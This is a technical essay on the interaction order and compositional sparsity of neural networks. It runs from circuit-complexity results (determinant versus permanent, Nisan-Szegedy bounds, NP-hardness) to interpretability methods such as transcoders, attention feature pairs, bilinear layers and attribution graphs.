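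The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) writes out the machine's run as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each cell. A cell's next content depends only on a few symbols and the machine's internal state, so gates with at most three inputs can compute each update. If the machine stops after polynomially many steps, the circuit made of these gates has polynomial size and depth. Replacing each gate with a small group of neural units turns the circuit into a neural network.

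The theory was meant to explain why deep networks can handle many input variables. Danhofer and colleagues restate a result that a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters to approximate such a function of $d$ inputs to accuracy $\varepsilon$, while a deep network with matching structure needs on the order of $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. For ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, the shallow network may need ten billion parameters and the deep one a thousand, up to constant factors.

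The theorem is also a weak constraint because it is so general, excluding only functions that no fast algorithm computes. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives as a counterexample the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which does not split into a few functions of a few inputs each. This is a fair objection to the idea that a short formula always exists, but the definition allows polynomially many steps. The force on each mass is a sum of pairwise forces, so a simulation can advance the system in short time steps while handling two positions at a time. If gravitational motion counts as compositionally sparse, the property can hardly be used to tell plausible networks apart.

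The theorem also leaves open which decomposition a network uses, and Danhofer and colleagues list this among their open questions. The parity of eight bits, for example, can be computed by 135,135 different trees of two-input XORs, ignoring the order of the inputs at each gate. All of them have seven gates and the same output, but their intermediate features differ. The decomposition also depends on the choice of variables. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), an early review in this line of work, notes that sparsity depends on the basis, and that exploiting sparsity in learning requires knowing that basis.

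"Polynomially many" is also a loose limit, since it covers $n^2$ steps as well as $n^{20}$. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) tightens it by converting explicit computations into networks with stated depth, width and size. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) bounds the error of deep networks on such functions when the size of the weights is limited.

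Training may never find a good decomposition even when one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The researchers started with networks that each draw a picture, such as a skull, and that people had bred by repeatedly selecting images. These networks have clean, reusable parts, but only some of that structure came back when the researchers kept a network's sparse wiring and retrained its weights by gradient descent. The networks are tiny and the study does not measure interaction order, but it shows that a known decomposition is poor evidence of what a trained network does.

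### Determinant and permanent

A small circuit can have an enormous expansion. Poggio shows that if the outer function of a composition has degree $k$ and $s$ terms, and each inner function has at most $s'$ terms, the result has at most $s\,(s')^k$ terms. Over several layers, the number of terms can soon grow too large to list. But many functions with enormous expansions have no small circuit. Two polynomials can look almost identical even though only one of them has a small circuit.

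The determinant of a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n \times n$ matrix, both add up products of $n$ entries, one from each row and each column:

$$\det A = \sum_{\sigma} \text{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^n a_{i,\sigma(i)}, \qquad \text{perm}\, A = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^n a_{i,\sigma(i)} .$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over the $n!$ ways of matching rows to columns, and $\text{sgn}(\sigma)$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Both polynomials have $n^2$ inputs, interaction order $n$ and the same $n!$ products. For a 20 by 20 matrix, each has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms.

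Because of the minus signs, adding $t$ times the first row to the second leaves the two-by-two determinant unchanged, since $a(d+tb) - b(c+ta) = ad - bc$. The same step changes the permanent to $ad + bc + 2tab$. Gaussian elimination uses such row operations to create zeros below the diagonal, after which the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries (with a sign change for each row swap). A 100 by 100 determinant takes fewer than a million arithmetic operations this way. Elimination uses division, but Berkowitz's algorithm needs only additions and multiplications and still has polynomial size.

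For the permanent, the best known circuits have size of about $2^n$. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no circuit of additions and multiplications computes it in polynomial size, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23, 2026, as Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound, a size of at least

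$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})} = n^{\Omega((\log n)^{1/3})} .$$

The exponent of $n$ grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, which rules out polynomial-size circuits. But the exponent grows slowly. The cube root of $\log_2 n$ is 2.2 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 2.7 for a million. The bound is therefore still far below $2^n$, the size of the known circuits.

Every step in these circuits has order at most two, since an addition has order one and a multiplication has order two. Both polynomials therefore have the same layerwise order, end-to-end order and number of terms, and only circuit size separates them. Moderately limiting depth would not separate them unless size were also limited. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that every polynomial-size circuit of this kind, for a polynomial of moderate degree, has an equivalent with depth of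 order $(\log n)^2$, so the determinant has a circuit that is both small and shallow.

The theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks. Circuits of additions and multiplications may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP does not imply the corresponding separation for logic circuits. Nobody has proved that a small ReLU network can't compute the permanent of every matrix of zeros and ones, though such a network would be very surprising.

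### What exact end-to-end order excludes

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that a single-bit output of exact order $d$ depends on at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ inputs. If flipping input $i$ changes the output somewhere, then half the difference between the outputs with $x_i = 1$ and $x_i = -1$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d-1$. However we fix the inputs outside one of its largest products, no larger product can cancel that product, so the remaining polynomial is nonzero for at least one setting of the product's $d-1$ or fewer inputs. Flipping $x_i$ therefore changes the output on at least one in $2^{d-1}$ input settings.

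The sum of these flip probabilities over all inputs is the total influence, which is at most $d$ because it is a weighted average of the orders of the function's terms. If each relevant input contributes at least $1/2^{d-1}$ to this sum, there are at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ relevant inputs.

The same reasoning excludes rare exceptions. Unless the output is constant, each of its two values occurs on at least one in $2^d$ inputs.

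| Exact order | Most inputs that can matter | Rows in the truth table | Rarest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 80 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 in 32 |

Suppose we know that a network with 10,000 input bits and a yes-or-no output has order three. Flipping a relevant input changes the output in at least a quarter of the settings of the other inputs, so flipping each input in 100 random settings would miss a given relevant one with a probability below one in a trillion. At most 12 inputs are relevant, and the outputs for their combinations, at most 4,096 of them, describe the network completely.

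The exponential growth in the table does occur. For example, a function that uses ten address bits to select and return one of 1,024 data bits has order 11 but depends on 1,034 inputs.

Establishing the exact order is harder. Changing a function of order three at a single one of its $2^n$ inputs raises its order to $n$, so random tests cannot confirm an exact order. Confirming it requires an argument from the function's structure. Bun gives the example of a procedure that always reaches its answer after reading at most $d$ bits, choosing each bit based on the earlier ones. Such a procedure has order at most $d$.

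### Approximate order and real-valued outputs

Orders are measured up to a tolerance, and neither guarantee holds once a tolerance is allowed. Majority has a bounded order at any fixed tolerance, yet it depends on every voter. A low measured order doesn't rule out rare exceptions either. For example, suppose a function returns $x_1$ unless 20 other bits are all on, in which case it returns the opposite. Its exact order is 21, but the exception affects only about one input in a million, so the order is one at any tolerance above 0.0004 percent of the variance.

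A low-order claim that allows some error is still useful for typical inputs. If the terms above order $d$ carry little weight, the function cannot be, for example, the parity of more than $d$ bits. An algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which Bun presents, can then estimate all the coefficients up to order $d$ from random examples and predict the output with few errors. For 1,000 inputs and order two, there are 500,501 coefficients to estimate.

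Approximate degree limits the error on every input, so it is a stricter standard and rules out more. The exact degree of a Boolean function is at most a constant times the square of its approximate degree, so a low approximate degree still limits the number of relevant inputs, but less tightly. AND of $n$ bits shows what is lost, because it is true on only one input in $2^n$ even though its approximate degree is just $\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant factor.

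A low-order function with real-valued outputs can depend on any number of inputs, but its number of coefficients is still limited. Someone who knows that a score has order two in 1,000 bits can recover it exactly from 500,501 well-chosen measurements, though that may not be enough to answer a given question about the score.

### Searching for the worst case

Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, even when each gate has only two inputs and a four-row truth table, and running the circuit on any one input is quick. A fast method for deciding this would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

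Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A circuit can take one bit per user, marking who is in the group, and output 1 if the group has 300 members and every pair are friends. Some input makes this circuit output 1 exactly when such a group exists. The general proof applies Poggio's construction to the program that checks solutions, unrolling it into a circuit of small gates that can output 1 exactly when a solution exists. Searching for an input that makes a circuit output 1 is therefore hard even when each of the circuit's steps is easy to understand.

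Restricting the inputs to bits is part of the difficulty. If a polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications has moderate degree, trying random numbers quickly shows whether its polynomial is zero. But this test doesn't show whether the polynomial is zero on all bit inputs. For example, $x(1-x)$ is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and nonzero for every other number.

Low end-to-end order does not remove the problem if the output is a real number. With order one, finding the largest value is trivial, because each bit can follow the sign of its own coefficient. With order two it is already NP-hard. Given a graph, assign $+1$ or $-1$ to each node, and count the edges whose ends have different signs:

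$$\sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} \frac{1 - x_i x_j}{2} .$$

Maximising this quadratic is the Max Cut problem. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can be cut. For 100 nodes, the formula has at most 4,951 coefficients, but there are $2^{99}$ ways to split the nodes into two groups.

A standard approximation method, which replaces the bits with vectors, guarantees a cut of at least about 88 percent of the maximum. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the results OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

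This hardness is consistent with Nisan and Szegedy's theorem. Whether a quadratic ever exceeds a threshold is a new function with a yes-or-no output, and its order can be far above two. A language model makes a similar comparison when it picks the token with the highest score, so the choice can have high order even when the scores have low order.

NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle than people assumed until recently. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The algorithm has no practical benefit so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables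 and clauses. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the speed-up does not extend to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The usual translation of a circuit adds one variable per gate, so trying every input may still be faster for a circuit with many more gates than inputs. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is still open, though Aaronson is 96 percent confident that they do not.

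Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) observes that algorithms for NP-complete problems have improved so much that, in practice, people rarely meet an unsolvable instance unless they look for one. NP-completeness concerns the whole family of circuits, so searching for the worst input of one particular trained network may be feasible.

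## What does a transcoder measure within one step?

Claiming that every layer of a trained network has low order requires a list of the steps the network actually takes. Researchers often get this list from a transcoder, which replaces an MLP layer with many features that each sum their inputs and then apply a threshold. The input to the threshold is additive in earlier features by design, but the threshold itself can create interactions of any order, which the connections between features do not show.

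### Encoder, threshold and decoder

Others had proposed transcoders before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned them into a method for tracing computations through MLP layers. Their transcoder takes the vector $x$ that enters the layer and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

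Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The feature's activation $z_i$ is the dot product of $e_i$ and $x$ plus a bias, or zero if that number is negative. The output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

An ordinary MLP layer has the same form. The transcoder is much wider, and its training keeps most activations at zero by minimising

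$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term makes the transcoder match the layer's output, and the second penalises activity. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of these models, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder.

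Transcoders have an advantage over sparse autoencoders in that they simplify the connections between features across an MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder describes the vector before or after the layer but leaves the layer's neurons in place, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one passes through thousands of nonlinear functions and changes from input to input. With a transcoder, each path through the layer goes through a single feature.

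### Direct weights

If transcoders supply the MLP outputs, the residual stream contains $z_s d_s$ for every earlier feature $s$, because each layer adds its output to the stream. A later feature $t$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector, so feature $s$ contributes

$$z_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of its threshold. The activation $z_s$ depends on the prompt. The direct weight $d_s \cdot e_t$, also called a virtual weight, depends only on the trained vectors. If $d_s = (2, 1, 0)$ and $e_t = (0.5, 1, 3)$, the weight is 2, and an activation of 3 contributes 6.

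The same calculation works for the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest direct weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They inferred that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any text that activated it.

Two other parts of a transformer would spoil this additivity. Attention does so because its weights depend on the features at both positions. Models also normalise the stream before each layer reads it, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Every active feature affects that divisor, so every feature slightly rescales the effects of all the others. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and divisors, and then treat them as constants. An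 attention head is then a fixed linear map, and the input to the threshold of feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s z_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{constant},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the direct route and the routes through attention heads. The constant includes whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

This sum is exact for the frozen model whatever the original network does. It is therefore no evidence that the network combines features additively.

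### Interference

A direct weight between two features can be large even though they never affect each other in practice. This happens because of superposition. Feature directions overlap, so reading along one also picks up others, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but among ten million random directions, the closest match to a given one has a cosine of about 0.08.

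In an 18-layer model, the *Circuit Tracing* researchers looked at a feature that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of its largest direct weights came from features with no clear relation to games. They corrected for this by taking into account how often features are active together. One correction replaces the weight $V_{st}$ from $s$ to $t$ with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st} ,$$

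where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. A pair that is never active together gets zero, and with this ranking many more of the top connections made sense.

But the correction also hides some real interactions. Suppose a feature computes "A and not B". B has a strong negative weight, but the feature is never active when B is, so the corrected weight is zero, even though B is the reason the function has order two. The researchers note that their correction handles inhibition badly, and that it can also rank a tiny weight highly just because two features often occur together.

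Thresholds also reduce interference, so not every threshold is there to compute a joint effect. Two on-off features $f_1$ and $f_2$ can share one dimension if the network stores $f_1 - f_2$. Then $\text{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ returns $f_1$ unless both are on. This equals $f_1 - f_1f_2$ exactly, which has order two, but the product is almost always zero if both features are rare. According to Shi and colleagues, the unexplained variance approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas a linear readout always leaves at least half the variance unexplained.

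### The order of a thresholded sum

An additive input does not make a feature low-order, as the AND unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n - n + 1)$ has already shown. The order of a thresholded sum at a tolerance depends on the height of the threshold. The table shows this for four independent bits that are each on half the time, with $s$ as their sum:

| Unit | Bits needed to activate it | Additive share of variance | Order at 10% tolerance | Exact order |
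|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(s)$ | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ | 2 | 95% | 1 | 4 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s-2)$ | 3 | 70% | 2 | 4 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s-3)$ | 4 | 27% | 3 | 4 |

All four units give each bit a direct weight of 1, so when all four bits are on, each bit contributes 1 to the threshold's input in every row. The units differ only in their bias, so someone who looks only at the connections can't tell the plain sum from the AND.

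Transcoder features are active on few tokens, but that doesn't mean they belong in the bottom rows, because a feature that copies a single rare input is also rarely active and has order one. To find a feature's order, one has to either know the threshold and which combinations of inputs occur, or switch the inputs on and off in combination.

### The parallelogram constraint

Although a thresholded sum can have very high order, it cannot compute some functions of order two. Suppose a unit should detect that two digits add up to 5, and that it receives separate features for the first digit $a$ and the second digit $b$. The input to its threshold has the form $h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$, so

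$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

Both sides equal $p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2c$. If the unit is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, so the unit is also active on 1+3 (sum 4) or 2+4 (sum 6). *Circuit Tracing* calls this the parallelogram constraint. It extends the argument that no additive function computes XOR to additive functions followed by a threshold.

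A thresholded sum can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except XOR and its negation. The share falls quickly with more inputs, to 104 of 256 functions for three bits and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

The feature "the sum ends in 5" has order two in the digit features, because it is a sum of ten products such as "the first digit is 6" times "the second digit is 9". A unit that is never active on a pair with a different final digit can detect only one of these products. Even 6+9 and 9+6 need separate units, since a unit active on both would also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. Covering all pairs of digits therefore takes 100 such units, and the next layer can detect each final digit by adding the outputs of ten of them.

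### Adding 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* found features of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model completed "calc: 36+59=". The paper used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, but each feature still applies a threshold to a sum.

The computation runs along parallel paths. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature labeled "_6 + _9", which promotes a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths use the approximate sizes of the two numbers to activate a feature for "the sum is about 92". The paths combine to give 95. The lookup features are the intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint requires.

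To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on the rest. Reversing either final-digit group suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features of the inputs produced the opposite pattern. With "ends in 6" reversed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

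Addition is also unusual because researchers can check a feature on every case. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Earlier, using only ordinary text examples, they had made mistakes such as taking a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. The "_6 + _9" feature has order two in the digits and needs no earlier lookup step, while a feature that detects sums ending in 5 does need one.

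The tests support the separate paths better than they support the lookup table. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders split a computation into many tiny pieces and may represent it less efficiently than the model does. They cite other work suggesting that models store numbers in a geometric arrangement that makes arithmetic simple.

A small example shows how this could happen. If the model has the sum $s = a + b$ as a graded number, then

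$$\text{ReLU}(s-4) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-5) + \text{ReLU}(s-6)$$

is 1 when $s = 5$ and 0 for every other whole number. Each unit obeys the parallelogram constraint, and the combination escapes it because the units have different signs. Seventeen such units, together with $s$ itself, can detect every sum of two digits, compared with 100 lookup units. But on average about eight of the seventeen are active at once, while only one lookup unit is. Since training penalises active features, a transcoder could settle on the lookup table even if the model used the shorter method.

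### What freezing attention leaves out

When the attention weights are held constant, the connections show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". With frozen attention, the explanation is only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text.

Attention begins with a score for each pair of positions. The head applies one matrix to the stream at the position that is looking (the query) and another to the stream at the position it might look at (the key), and takes the dot product. If the two streams are sums of features with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$, the score is

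$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $s_{ij}$ depends only on the two feature directions and the head's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula for features from sparse autoencoders. The score has order two in the features of both positions, and every pair has one query feature and one key feature. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions.

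Kamath and colleagues used this expansion in July 2025 to list the feature pairs that contribute most to a score. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and computed how much each head contributes to each connection. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. These heads were about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. Removing the features for names of aunts and uncles from their key side made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

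Their most informative case for interaction order is a yes-or-no question, whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, while "red" does the reverse. Injecting "red" and suppressing "yellow" on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

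A thresholded sum cannot make this comparison in general. If it is active on yellow bananas and red strawberries, it must also be active on red bananas or yellow strawberries. A score can get all four right because it multiplies features instead of adding them.

The score is only the first step. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{e^{\text{score}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}} .$$

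If a feature pair adds 5 to the score of every position, it changes no attention weight, however large its contribution to the chosen position looks. The exponential also turns sums into products, since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so the weights can contain joint terms of every order. Each weight then multiplies the content that the head moves. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions. They can list the contributions at every position, but they have to search by hand for the ones that kept attention away from a position.

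The list of pairs also depends on the features that go into it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find matching query and key features without training sparse autoencoders, probes or any other model.

### Layers of order two

Instead of measuring a layer's order, one can build layers whose order is known. Many current models use gated MLP layers, which apply two matrices to the input, pass one result through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

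$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx) .$$

Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs, so the layer has order two. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report that bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated layers when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

A symmetric matrix $Q$ describes all the pair interactions behind a given output direction. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ turn the output into a sum of squares:

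$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

A product of two features $p$ and $q$ appears in this form as one positive and one negative square, because $pq = \tfrac14(p+q)^2 - \tfrac14(p-q)^2$. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An output feature they call "not-good" depends mainly on pairs that combine a negation, such as "not", with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so both kinds have to be present. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The squares for these two eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation when it was active, and 0.76 when its activation was large.

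The researchers picked this circuit because it was clear, but they also tested output features more broadly in three models with up to 16 layers. For most features, the two largest squares had a correlation above 0.75 with the activation. The correlation measures how few directions a feature needs. The feature's order is a separate property, and it is two even when $Q$ has hundreds of large eigenvalues.

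The parallelogram constraint also doesn't apply to bilinear units. For example, if $s$ is the sum of two digits, $(s-4)(6-s)$ is positive only when $s = 5$. The guarantee of order two applies only to the layer's output vector. The output features can have a higher order, because the sparse autoencoder that produces them applies its own threshold to the quadratic expression.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes PolySAE, a related design that leaves the model unchanged and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the autoencoder. These terms increase the parameter count by about 3 percent on GPT-2 small.

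### Polynomial fits to ordinary layers

One can fit a low-degree polynomial to an ordinary MLP layer and measure the error. In the simplest test of this kind, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits the best linear map to each MLP layer's recorded inputs and outputs, replaces the layer with that map, and measures how much worse the model predicts new text. A linear map has order one in any features that add up to the layer's input, so the result does not depend on the choice of dictionary.

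Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They tested the formulas on a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. Quadratic fits explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fits also captured directions that the network relies on. When they removed the ten directions used by the linear fit from the images, the network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, although people could still recognise the digits.

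A fit this good is not very surprising, because for a single ReLU with zero-mean Gaussian input, the linear term accounts for 73 percent of the variance and the quadratic term for 23 percent. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, the unit is active only 2.3 percent of the time and those shares are 9 and 26 percent. Good quadratic fits to densely active neurons are therefore weak evidence that quadratics would fit sparsely active transcoder features well.

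The number of parameters also limits the method. For $d$ neurons and $k$ inputs, a fit of degree $n$ needs $d\,k^n$ parameters. With 16,384 neurons and 4,096 inputs, a degree-two fit needs about 275 billion, and a degree-three fit needs more than $10^{15}$. Belrose and Rigg therefore regard degree two as the practical limit and leave transformers to future work.

### Jacobians

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to make each output feature of an MLP layer depend on few input features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the layer's input and one on its output, and added a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of slopes that measure how a small change in each input feature affects each output feature. Each autoencoder keeps 32 features active per token, so at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ slopes can be nonzero. The penalty left far fewer large slopes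 and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The slopes were also much sparser in trained Pythia models than in the same models with random weights, so at least part of the sparsity comes from training.

A slope describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from input activations whose median was 2.5. For 97.7 percent of pairs of input and output features, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly. They conclude that the layer is mostly linear in these features.

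This result does not show that the layer has low order, because it comes from changing one input at a time. The product $x_1x_2$ is exactly linear in each input when the other stays fixed, yet it is purely an interaction. The same is true of a product of 32 inputs. A test of order has to change two or more features together, or check whether the slope for one feature stays the same when others change.

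*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a measure that addresses joint effects between features from a sparse dictionary covering several layers. For each neuron and token, the measure identifies the feature with the largest contribution and computes the error from ignoring the others. If only one feature ever reached each neuron, this error would be zero, and the layer would be a sum of functions of single features.

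### How closely transcoders match the layer

Lindsey and colleagues' alternative to the transcoder is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. It replaces the MLP layer with

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x ,$$

where $\phi$ is a threshold function. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, scaled up or down. A transform applies a whole matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input when it is active, so what it writes depends on what it reads. This builds products into the layer, because the gate's value multiplies the transformed input. The matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

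The smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layer better than transcoders that had equally few active units and took 1,024 times as much computation to train. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues also found that the MOLT's Jacobian matched the original layer's much better than the transcoders' did, and that the transcoders' match got worse as they grew. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in its input along only 50 directions, while the original layer can respond along many more. However, the researchers found individual transforms hard to interpret, and they describe the work as preliminary.

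*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 publicly available transcoders and finds many features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they account for about half or more of all activations. They also explain most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's.

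The neurons in these models are gated, so each one multiplies two sums. At high activations, a neuron is roughly bilinear and has order two in the features it reads. The matching transcoder feature replaces this product with a single thresholded sum. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature was typically active on about a third of the tokens that activated its neuron. The feature approximates the upper part of the neuron's range, and its order can differ from the neuron's.

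Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and trained a small linear correction on their output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Which description is better can therefore depend on whether the tolerance is stated as a share of the layer's variance or in terms of the model's predictions.

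The remaining features depend heavily on the random starting point of training. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In one with a million features, only 22,000 had a match. If a feature appears in only one of two runs, an interaction order measured with it may reflect that transcoder rather than the layer.

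## What does an attribution graph say about the whole computation?

An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to a model's output on one prompt. It joins many transcoder steps into paths from the prompt to the answer, with a number on each connection. Because these numbers describe only that prompt and add up by construction, they can't show the end-to-end interaction order. To find that order, researchers have to switch features off separately and together.

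### Nodes and edges

To build a graph, researchers run the model on the prompt, record which transcoder features are active at each token position, and freeze attention and normalisation as before. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* have four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. Adding these errors back makes the substitute model match the original exactly on this prompt.

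The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $z_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times its direct weight on $t$. It is one term in the sum that enters $t$'s threshold. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output always ends at one of these. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one node, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the open-source library circuit-tracer repeats this for every node. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

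### Influence over paths

To find the important nodes, *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of $A^2$ add up all paths of two edges, those of $A^3$ all paths of three, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of

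$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forwards, so powers of $A$ beyond the length of the longest path are zero. Multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \dots$ by $I - A$ cancels everything except $I$, which gives the formula on the right.

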